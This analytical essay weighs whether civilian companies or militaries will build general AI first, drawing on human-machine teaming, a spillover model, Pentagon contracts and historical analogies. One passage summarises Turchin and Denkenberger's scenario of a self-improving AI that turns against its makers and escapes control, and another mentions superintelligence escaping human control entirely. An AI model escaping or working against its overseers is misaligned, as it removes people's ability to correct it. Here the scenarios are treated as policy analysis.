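# Will general AI be built by civilians before militaries? The argument from integrated human-machine systems and the evidence

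## What counts as civilian, as military and as first

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The civilian-first claim is that companies, universities or other civilian organisations will build it before any armed force does. Some supporters reason from the way people and machines work together. Others reason from economics. Ding and Dafoe, for example, argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that civilians provide the momentum behind a technology with uses across the whole economy.

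Being first matters if the first owner gains something that later owners cannot easily take back. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which contains one of the earliest uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", warned that if advanced AI fully automated weapons production, two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start a military build-up before the other did. Today the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets out the reasoning of people who want the United States to race for it. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage over every state without it, so letting a rival have it first would be intolerable. The paper adds that this advantage is relative, so gaining it would require one state to develop the technology unimpeded, and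 other states could use force or coercion to stop it.

Analysts at CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, argue that the prospect of a permanent advantage has already set off a race. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* rates the first-mover advantage lower, because war is competitive and opponents adapt in ways that would stop even a perfect intelligence from winning easily. These arguments concern which country is first, while the civilian-first claim concerns which kind of organisation is first. A company's lead becomes a military advantage only when an armed force can buy, borrow or seize what the company has made.

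### General AI, narrow AI and the height of the bar

Narrow AI is AI for a particular task or family of tasks. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, give the standard example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else. They also note that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

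An armed force can lead the world in autonomous weapons without competing to build general AI. Armed forces have plenty of narrow AI, some of it very advanced. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, lists an unmanned strike aircraft, a robot ship for tracking submarines and a South Korean sentry gun. The group judged these systems "not even a small step" towards AGI, because acting on a complicated set of rules is different from setting one's own goals. It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and thought AI that augments people much more promising. A 2019 study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, covered only narrow AI.

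JASON also saw no sign of a revolution in AGI in 2017. How badly that judgement has aged depends on what level of ability counts as AGI. A popular scale, proposed by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, grades a system by the share of people it outperforms. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises it, a competent system beats more than 50 per cent of people, an expert system more than 90 per cent, a virtuoso system more than 99 per cent and a superhuman system everybody. Below these is an "emerging" level, about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, listing ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI" and expert and virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved. Companies made all three systems, so if the emerging level counts as AGI,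 the claim that civilians would build it first had come true by 2023.

Other writers set the threshold for AGI differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes between weak AGI, which performs tasks at the level of an average person, partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual work on its own at expert level or beyond. The gap between weak and full AGI explains much of the dispute that began in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and no test is generally accepted.

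The doubters whom Musser interviewed seem to have a higher bar in mind, or a different one. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By that account, it keeps up with a leading researcher on the work he gives it, which puts it well ahead of most people. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet. His objection concerns how the machine learns, which is not part of a definition based on the work a machine can do.

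Civilian companies have therefore already built general AI, if the term means broad competence across many kinds of task. Whether they have built it is an open question if the term means matching top experts at virtually all tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, shows how hard it is to tell. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, yet the organisation that runs the test warns against reading even a top score as proof of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that policymakers cannot govern well without firmer measurements, and so lists the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

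Military leaders may not care much where the threshold for general AI is set. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that AI hacking systems that are faster and cheaper than people could greatly expand a military's capacity for cyberattack, and a hacking system does not have to be general.

### Four senses of "military"

A project can be military because an armed force pays for it, builds it with its own people, controls it, or uses it.

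Universities often build systems that someone else pays for. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded the type of institution behind each AGI project separately from its military connections. They found a cluster of academic projects, many of them funded by military research agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Whether these projects support the civilian-first claim depends on whether they are classified by who funded them or by who employed the researchers.

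How a civilian object is used can change its legal status. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that, under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. The rule covers even a data centre that a private company built for private customers. It is unclear how the rule applies to a model, or to training data that civilians and soldiers both rely on.

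Control is the hardest of the four to define. One workable test, from research on how often the US government controlled important inventions in the past, is that a government controls a system if it can make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Ordinary regulation does not meet this test. A joint project with a company or an ally does if the government keeps at least half of the decision-making power, even if it does not own all the intellectual property. The test is rough, because nobody can count decisions like votes, and a veto over release may matter more than a hundred design choices. Still, it is strict enough that a past grant from a government agency does not by itself make a technology government-controlled.

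Some government agencies are also civilian. The US laboratories that design nuclear weapons belong to the Department of Energy, and NASA, a civilian agency, ran the Moon landings. If an agency of that kind built the first general AI, the claim that civilians would be first could still be true, even though a private company had not built it. A defence ministry can also prepare for AGI without trying to build it. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officers and officials on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which tasks the committee with making policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems, following the technology's likely course and assessing what adversaries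 are doing. The section does not define AGI or direct the Pentagon to build it.

### Three senses of "first"

The first general AI may not be the first one that people outside the organisation that built it can use. For example, AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased internal model, more capable than the publicly available Astra, had generated a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it had then used Astra to formalise and verify the result.

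"First to exist" is the sense that matters most to a historian, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. A secret military project could make the civilian-first claim false in this sense without anyone noticing. Fitzgerald and colleagues used only openly published information, so they treated their count of projects as a lower bound.

The first deployment is easier to observe, at least for public products, though a company can deliver a model to an armed force before selling it to anyone else. "First" can also refer to the first general AI under a given party's control. If a company built and released a general AI and a government took it over a year later, civilians would have been first to build and deploy one, but the government would still be the first state to control one. No one may be first in this last sense, since CNAS also raises the prospect of a superintelligent system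 that escapes human control entirely.

### A commercial model on a classified network

For example, suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with private money, sells it to the public, and then supplies it to an armed force that runs it on a classified network.

This is close to what has happened in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, reported that the prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the whole department, and on 1 May 2026 it announced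 agreements with eight companies for classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

Private investors and customers paid for the underlying model, and the armed force paid to adapt it. The company built it, though this is slightly less clear-cut because all four contracts provide for exchanging information in both directions and the companies' engineers work closely with the department. Both civilians and soldiers use it.

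Control is the difficult part of the case. The company decides how to train the model and when to release a new version. The armed force decides which units get it and, within the contract, what they do with it. The two sides bargain over the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected the wording. OpenAI has also drawn three red lines, against domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* doubt that such lines mean much without explicit terms in the contract. Outsiders can hardly judge, because the Pentagon has published almost nothing about those terms, as Senator Warren's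 office complains in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

Under the test of control, the answer depends on what counts as the system. The government makes far fewer than half of the important decisions about the model as a whole, which the company also sells to the public. It may well make at least half of those about the copy on the classified network, because most of the remaining decisions there are about deployment.

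If this model turned out to be the first general AI, civilians would have built it, and it would have existed first in a company's data centre. Either the public or the armed force could have been first to use it, depending on who received it earlier. The civilian-first claim would be true, even though the armed force might have received the model no later than the public.

### High AGI and low AGI

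Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, proposes sorting AGI by the kind of institution it comes from. The terms are borrowed from international relations, where "high politics" means war and the survival of the state and "low politics" means trade and other routine business. Low AGI is commercial and public-facing. Its makers design for scale and breadth, answer to regulators and public opinion, and schedule their work around product releases and quarterly earnings. High AGI is a state's instrument for defence and intelligence. Its makers design for robustness and secrecy, answer to a national command, and schedule their work around missions and threats. A low AGI could be more capable than a high one, because the terms do not refer to ability.

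Max objects to the older label "dual-use", which means that a technology has both civilian and military applications. The label suggests one neutral technology that different people use for different purposes. Max argues that institutions shape what they make, so a system that a company designs for millions of customers will differ from one that a security service designs for secret work, even if both start from the same techniques. This view draws attention to secrecy and accountability, which a list of applications leaves out, and to the ways a system can cross the line between civilian and military. A state can reclassify commercial technology as a security matter, as the United States did with advanced chips in October 2022. Ideas also move from open research into secret programmes through recruitment, copying and espionage, but Max argues that open research's habits of cooperation do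 not carry over with them.

But the scheme groups payment, building, control and use together, and they don't all match for the commercial model on the classified network. That model is low AGI by origin but high AGI by use, and perhaps by control of the copy. Max calls arrangements that fall between the two categories "strategic ambiguity". The example given is China's policy of military-civil fusion, in which nominally commercial firms serve military ends while drawing on global research and supply chains. The Pentagon's contracts with companies that sell the same family of models to the public fit much of that description.

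## The argument from integrated human-machine systems

Under the Pentagon's contracts, companies build general-purpose models and the military works out how its people can use them. Several writers on defence would approve of this division, because they expect the advantage in war to go to whoever combines people and machines best, even if someone else has better machines. A military that believed this might leave civilians to build general AI.

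Military writers usually call combining people with AI or robots in operations "human-machine teaming". The term "integrated human-machine system" is broader and covers any people and machines that do a job together, in a research laboratory as well as a tank crew. Integrating machines into tank crews affects what an armed force wants to build, and integrating them into laboratories affects how fast anyone can build it.

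Nobody seems to have published the civilian-first argument from integration in full. The closest is an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer. He describes the White House and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as working to build the best AI, and he urges the Department of Defense to prepare to use it. But the preparations he proposes are factories, laboratories, test ranges and satellite links, and he says almost nothing about teams of people and machines. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that companies will build the AI. Versions A and B below are therefore reconstructed from claims that different writers make separately. Version C, which favours armed forces, comes from Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*.

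### Three versions

Version A is about what armed forces choose to work on.

1. An armed force gains more, and sooner, by teaming its people with narrow AI than by trying to build general AI.
2. Armed forces put their effort where they gain most and soonest.
3. Armed forces therefore leave general AI to civilians.
4. Civilians have the money, the skills and a motive to build it.
5. Civilians therefore build it first.

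The argument also needs premise 4, which is unrelated to integration, because civilians could fail to build general AI even if armed forces never try. Step 3 has to hold for every armed force capable of building general AI, because a single exception, perhaps a secret one, would put the conclusion in doubt.

Version B is about how research gets done.

1. The organisation whose AI research advances fastest will build general AI first.
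2. Research advances fastest where people and machines work together best.
3. Civilian laboratories combine people and machines better than military ones do.
4. Civilians therefore build general AI first.

Version C reaches the opposite conclusion, and its threshold is superintelligence.

1. An AI that cooperates with its owners improves faster than one that has to fight them.
2. An AI and its owners cooperate to most effect when the owners want power in the outside world.
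3. Owners who want that are mostly armed forces or organisations like them.
4. A military project will therefore probably build the first superintelligent AI.

### Licklider's interim

The idea that people and computers together will outdo either alone, at least for a while, is almost as old as the field of AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect cannot eat without the tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect. He contrasted this with two existing arrangements. In one, a machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to do what the machine cannot. In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine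 work.

Licklider's evidence came from trying to record what he did during working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He also described a military commander who wanted a computer's help with a battle. The commander would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, by which time the battle would be over.

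Licklider conceded that, in the distant future, machines would dominate thinking without human partners. He cited a study group on the US Air Force's research problems, which estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. By his reckoning that left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, although he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He was wise to be cautious, since British defence planners were still arguing in 2018 that the future lay with teams of people and machines.

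Version B hardly depends on how long this interim lasts. It requires only that teams of people and machines remain the best way to do research until general AI exists, and by then someone has won the race to build it. Version A requires a longer interim, because an armed force that has invested in teaming benefits only while its people still add something.

### Why an armed force might prefer teaming

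In 2017, JASON advised the Pentagon to favour AI that augments people over AGI. This advice is close to premise 1 of version A. The group had in mind the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to give the United States an advantage over near-equal rivals, as nuclear weapons and then precision-guided munitions had done. The plan called for machines that react faster than people, joint decision-making by people and machines, help for soldiers in combat, and cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles. JASON concluded that no part of the plan depended on future advances in AGI, and that augmenting people was closer to real use than AGI.

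One of JASON's examples was a convoy of trucks with a driver only in the first. The other trucks would follow, using the driver's plans and the whole convoy's sensors. The convoy would still have trouble if a traffic light changed while it was passing through or a tyre went flat. But it looked more achievable than trucks that drove themselves everywhere, which the group thought would take at least a decade of hard work.

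JASON advised a modest effort on AGI because the field was not advancing rapidly, so the same reasoning would support a larger effort once progress sped up.

The group also noticed that armed forces could benefit from civilian work. Civilians had already trained neural networks to recognise ordinary images and put the networks in the public domain. A military laboratory could take such a network and retrain only the top few layers on its own images. This is an example of spillover, the share of a civilian advance that a military can obtain and use.

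The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on robotics and AI out to 2035, places the integration of people and machines "at the core of future military advantage". The ministry expected the most effective human-machine team to beat the newest or most expensive algorithm. It compared AI with aircraft between the world wars, which first scouted for battleships, then fought alongside them and finally destroyed them, although most advances in aircraft design had started in civilian use. It also thought the best AI systems were already in the civilian sector and would stay there, because commercial investment far exceeded any state's.

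Together these claims supply most of version A. The concept note does not supply the rest, because it covers only narrow AI, and the ministry warned that its assumptions and deductions would "no longer be valid" as AGI approached. The note compares a good team with a better algorithm when both use narrow AI, but premise 1 requires comparing a good team with an attempt at general AI. The ministry also relied on a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and more powerful machines, but a single chess tournament is weak evidence about war.

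The benefits of teaming might last for an economic reason. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information from data, from judgment, which means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the demand for judgment because somebody has to decide what each prediction is for. Similarly, people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Whether a machine can take over a task depends on how much data there is and how hard the judgment is.

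| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well alone, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect AI to make people more important to military power because war is full of poor data and hard judgments. A corporal with AI tools would have to read the predictions, decide whether to trust the data behind them, weigh local politics and sometimes repair the system. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that commercial success with AI may not carry over to war, where good data and clear judgment may be missing.

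This analysis concerns machines that predict, and Goldfarb and Lindsay state that the advances they describe are not progress towards AGI. A general AI might weigh the local politics as well as the corporal does. Intelligence alone would not give it the authority to decide what a country is fighting for, so that part of the human role should outlast the others. But a handful of people can set a country's aims, and premise 1 requires that the rest of the force also have something to do.

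### When teaming beats building

A small model, with purely illustrative numbers, makes it easier to see how much an armed force would lose by letting civilians build general AI first.

Suppose an armed force can spend a budget either on teaming its people with existing AI or on a project to build general AI. Teaming yields a benefit *I*. Being first to general AI is worth *V*, and the project raises the force's chance of being first by *p*. If civilians are first instead, the force still gets a share *s* of *V*, the spillover, by buying, borrowing or copying what they made. Coming first therefore adds only (1 − *s*)*V* to what the force would have had anyway, and the project is worth *p* times that. The force does better by teaming if

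*I* > *p*(1 − *s*)*V*.

Let *I* be 10, *V* be 1,000 and *p* be 0.02. With a spillover of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 4, so the force should integrate. With a spillover of 0.1 it is 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18, so the force should build. The two choices are equally good at a spillover of 0.5. The last two rows of the table change *V* and *p*.

| *V* | *p* | *s* | *p*(1 − *s*)*V* | Better choice when *I* = 10 |
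|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 4 | Teaming |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 18 | Building |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 40 | Building |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 4.5 | Teaming |

Version A therefore depends on access to civilian AI. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence expected the best technology to become harder to access, except in a national crisis, as companies and states grew less willing to share. It noted that some Western companies had publicly refused to work with defence agencies, while other states had passed laws giving them rights of access to expertise, technology and data. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies for classified work suggest that spillover in the United States was high in 2026, though a company's refusal or a dispute over terms could lower it quickly.

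Access to civilian models also affects how much an armed force gains from teaming people with machines, because it needs models to team them with. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, reports in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that the US system Smart Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's Claude brought a further tenfold increase. Claude is a general-purpose civilian model. An armed force that lost access to such models would gain less from teaming and more from building its own.

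*V* is the hardest number to choose. People who think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over every other state are in effect choosing a very large *V*. When *V* is 10,000, teaming is not the better choice even with a spillover of 0.8. Perry World House's speculative examples include a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent and a battlefield where nothing can hide. No single value of *V* could fit every definition of AGI. Lindsay (2025), who distrusts the excitement, complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life.

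The result also depends on the country. A state without a leading AI company can expect little spillover, but it probably lacks the chips and researchers to build general AI itself, so *p* is tiny and teaming may still be sensible. Version A is weakest for a state that could plausibly win the race but expects little help if someone else wins. Suppose that, without a military project, a friendly company and a rival country's company are equally likely to be first, and that a military project would reduce their chances by equal amounts. If the friendly company would share 0.8 of the value and the rival none, the average spillover is 0.4, the right-hand side comes to 12, and the force should build.

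The model leaves out some things that favour teaming. Teaming brings benefits sooner than general AI does. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a ten-year wait roughly halves *V*, which lowers the figure of 18 to about 9 and makes teaming the better choice. Practice with today's models probably also makes an armed force quicker to use tomorrow's, so teaming itself raises the spillover. The UK ministry had a similar idea when it called for exploiting commercial technology faster than potential adversaries could. The advantage of earlier benefits shrinks, however, as general AI gets closer, and Lacey still expects AGI by 2035 after doubling the most pessimistic forecast he cites. A rich armed force can also do both, in which case it has to decide how to divide its resources between them.

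### Whether people slow the machines down

Lacey disputes premise 1 of version A, which assumes that people will keep contributing to the team. He thinks they will soon be a handicap. He argues that an armed force will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they approve each action, or even "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. He imagines a war between forces with AGI in which millions of software agents attack and defend networks while thousands of drone swarms fight. In such a war, a side that slows its machines so that a person can think gives the other side time to destroy it.

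Supporters of teaming accept part of this. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) calls for the US Army to build partnerships that make better decisions than either people or AI alone, but it expects machines to outpace people under traditional ways of combining the two, and to take over more and more of the smaller tasks. In trials described by the UK Ministry of Defence, one operator could handle four or five systems if none of them needed close attention, but flying a single aircraft through difficult terrain could occupy an operator completely. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to them as a single object. The number of systems one person can control therefore depends a good deal on how engineers arrange the work.

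How much a pause hurts also depends on the kind of fighting. One of the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez's guests expects competition to push people out of the loop, but over decades. He expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, while logistics slow physical war.

The usual reply to the objection is that machines are not reliable enough to fight alone, and that somebody has to answer for what they do. Removing people from an unreliable system may only make it hit the wrong target sooner. JASON worried that neural networks fail in ways that people have very little intuition for. The UK ministry, which drew on lessons from incidents with US automated air defences, feared that complex automated systems would collapse when they failed rather than get gradually worse, as simpler ones do. It also reasoned that reliability limits how many machines one person can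 supervise, because as the number grows, a loss of reliability makes operators trust the whole system less and work harder to check it.

The second part of the reply concerns accountability. JASON's scientists, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, call the difficulty of verifying such systems "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially in lethal systems. Brenner argues more generally in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) adds that missing and corrupted data will keep AI from eliminating strategic surprise, and that nobody can rely on AI for judgment.

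The reply is stronger on reliability than on accountability. A lawful state has a reason to keep people involved, because somebody must answer for a killing, but this does not stop a less scrupulous opponent from winning. Reliability does affect who wins, but it favours human-machine teams only while people catch more errors than they cause. The UK Ministry of Defence itself foresaw that some highly automated weapons might comply better with the laws of war, and that a state might then find it hard to justify not using them. If an AI filtered information until only one choice looked rational, as the ministry also warned it could, the person would have only nominal control over the decision.

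Lacey keeps a role for people, but most of their work happens before the war. Officers working with AI would write the commander's intent, a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that guides every later decision the machines make. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this is judgment specified in advance. They think it works where people can define precisely when to take which action, and that this is rarely possible in war. Lacey concedes that AGI may prove brittle in situations outside its training data. The disagreement is about whether anyone can write out beforehand what people would want in situations they have not imagined.

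If Lacey is right, human-machine teaming loses much of its value in battle, and the first premise of version A no longer holds. The civilian-first claim could still be true. Lacey expects Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI to release AGI, and he asks the armed forces to prepare for it.

### The laboratory as a human-machine system

Slowness matters less in a laboratory, because nobody attacks while a researcher checks a machine's result. An hour spent checking only delays the work by an hour. Lacey's objection is therefore weaker against Version B, though researchers in a close race will still feel some pressure to check less.

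Premise 2 of version B, that research goes fastest where people and machines work together best, fits what Licklider found in his own work. AI research also fits the scheme Goldfarb and Lindsay devised for war. Experiments produce plenty of data, and tests of a model's abilities give researchers fairly clear goals, but deciding what to investigate still takes difficult judgment. Machines can therefore do much of the work, and people can still contribute.

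The evidence for premise 3, that civilian laboratories combine people and machines better, is weaker. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence said the competition for talent was very unequal. Large technology companies were buying smaller ones for their staff, at an average of $5 million to $10 million per expert, and the ministry expected to struggle to compete. Much of its own data was fragmented or locked inside suppliers' software. In 2017 JASON found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big datasets and many graphics processors could do leading research. But these are advantages in people, data and computing power, and a company with all three could combine them badly and still be ahead because it was rich.

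An armed force could narrow the gap by hiring researchers and giving them the best model on the market, but it would find it harder to get a model that a company had not yet released. The laboratory that builds a new model can use it for research before anyone else does, which should help it build the next one. Version B is therefore better at explaining why a leader stays ahead than why the leader is civilian. If an armed force had taken the lead early, the same process would have helped it stay ahead.

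Armed forces do have some data that companies lack. Lacey thinks the US military is exceptionally good at producing material for training AI to fight, from recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations. He expects this material to yield a "warfighting-specific AGI", or something close to it, even if general AI takes decades. Such a system would still be narrow AI, so building it would not make an armed force the first to build general AI.

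### The case for a military project

The cooperation in version C is between an AI and its owners. Turchin and Denkenberger consider two ways an AI might become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. In the first scenario, it turns against its makers early and has to escape while it rebuilds itself. These tasks conflict because escaping requires a small, agile program that attends to the outside world, while self-improvement requires a larger program that spends long periods attending to its own workings. An AI that rebelled early would also have more enemies. In the second scenario, people help the AI at every stage and restart it if it stalls. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that when many teams compete, the team whose AI cooperates completely will move faster and more smoothly.

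They then argue that the winning AI will be one whose owners help it gain as much power as possible in the outside world. Owners who want dominance, who will most likely be military or "military-oriented", are more likely to do this than owners who want to solve "exotic math problems".

This step is weak, because an AI can cooperate just as fully with owners who want to sell software or prove theorems, and its research should go just as smoothly. Owners who want power might well win a later struggle between rival AIs, which is Turchin and Denkenberger's main subject, but the early advantage comes from the agreement between the AI and its owners, whatever they agree about. Companies may even find agreement easier to reach, since a model that a company has trained to refuse some requests probably cooperates better with that company than with an army. The Pentagon wants a tool that seldom refuses,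 which suggests that it has met this problem.

Turchin and Denkenberger also make several points that favour civilians. They describe the commercial sector as the most innovative in AI design and say the main race is between companies and universities, though they allow that large secret military projects could exist. They observe that armed forces have rarely invested in fundamental science, and suggest that a self-improving organisation like Google may offer "the best soil" for the kind of project they have in mind.

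In their account, armed forces have been good at taking a promising line of research and speeding it up with money and concentrated effort, as with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers in the 1940s. If the military value of AI became clear, a government could take over civilian research, as they say happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. The state would then control the final stage of work that civilians had begun. Whether civilians still counted as the builders would depend on how much work remained when the state stepped in.

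## Where a general-purpose technology tends to appear, and when states take over

AI researchers compare AI with electricity more often than with the atomic bomb. Private companies developed electricity, and armed forces bought it. People who expect general AI to develop as electricity did think companies will build it and keep it, while others expect a state to intervene, as with the bomb.

### Why civilians have the momentum

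Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it keeps improving, has many kinds of use in many industries, and gains much of its value from changes in other technologies. Ding and Dafoe say the screw falls short because a large part of industry uses it, but only to fasten things together. Electricity meets the whole definition. A factory owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once factories gave every machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power through the plant.

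From this definition, *Engines of Power* argues towards a claim about armed forces:

1. A general-purpose technology has many more civilian uses than military ones.
2. Every use gives someone a reason to fund improvements, train specialists and invent complementary devices, so most of the money, talent and invention gathers in the civilian economy.
3. Armed forces therefore rely on civilians for knowledge, skilled people and complementary inventions, and they rely on them more as the technology develops.
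4. The armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

Ding and Dafoe accept that armed forces have supported some general-purpose technologies early on, as the US Army Signal Corps did with the transistor, but argue that civilians drive their development afterwards. How much this supports the civilian-first claim depends on whether general AI would be a late improvement to an existing technology or a new technology that starts from a discovery nobody has made yet. A military laboratory could make such a discovery. But the systems that people were calling AGI in 2026 came from companies that had been selling chatbots for years, which makes a late improvement look more likely.

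The computer chip is a difficult case for the theory because companies built the chips but the state paid for most of them. Hickey (2024) notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that companies such as Fairchild Semiconductor once got up to 95 per cent of their revenue from the military or NASA. Hickey, who was working at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, contrasts this with today's AI developers, many of which have private funding and civilian customers.

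### Electricity, submarines and the bomb

By 1896, Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and inventor, was complaining about the pull of the civilian economy. Americans had invested many times more in electrical companies and university departments than in all the Navy's ships, and most sailors who became good at electrical work left for civilian life.

Russia's armed forces tried to make up for a weak civilian electrical industry by sponsoring research, training scientists, testing equipment and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. Their electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the First World War cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines.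 The Germans had access to the army's marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, built an effective military wireless system and was very good at intercepting other countries' messages.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines, which had few civilian uses, to test whether Russia trailed Britain in electrical equipment simply because it was poor or badly organised. Those problems should have held back submarines too, but Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as the best foreign designs.

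The comparison covers only two countries, and a lost battle has many causes. Submarines are also an imperfect control, because Russia depended on Germany for their engines. Still, the case shows a determined military with a large budget failing to create an electrical industry by itself. A military that wanted to build general AI without a strong civilian AI industry would have a similar problem.

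Nuclear weapons differ from electricity at the first step of the argument. Nuclear fission had a few military uses and, in 1942, no civilian customers, so only a state had a reason to fund it on a large scale. A country can also keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore treat nuclear technology as dual-use but not general-purpose.

Electricity was also slow to change war. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on American manufacturing came only in the 1920s, and military use spread most widely around the Second World War. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs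 of the early 2010s.

That date now looks late, though it isn't refuted. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil about three years after ChatGPT appeared, much faster than the Navy adopted radio. But buying a technology is only the start of the process that Ding and Dafoe describe, and most of the delay came from reorganising factories and retraining people. They accept that adoption may be speeding up in general. Unlike a dynamo, a general AI could also do some of the engineering and retraining itself.

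### How evenly a civilian lead spreads

Scholars disagree about which armed forces benefit when civilians lead. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) described a scenario in which commercial algorithms are close to what armed forces need. Companies in many countries would copy one another's advances and armed forces would soon get them too, so no country could keep a lead for long. He compared this with the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Ding and Dafoe object that getting a technology is different from absorbing it, since an army that buys one dynamo still has to electrify. They expect this slow process to favour countries with plenty of ordinary engineers, even over countries with a few star researchers.

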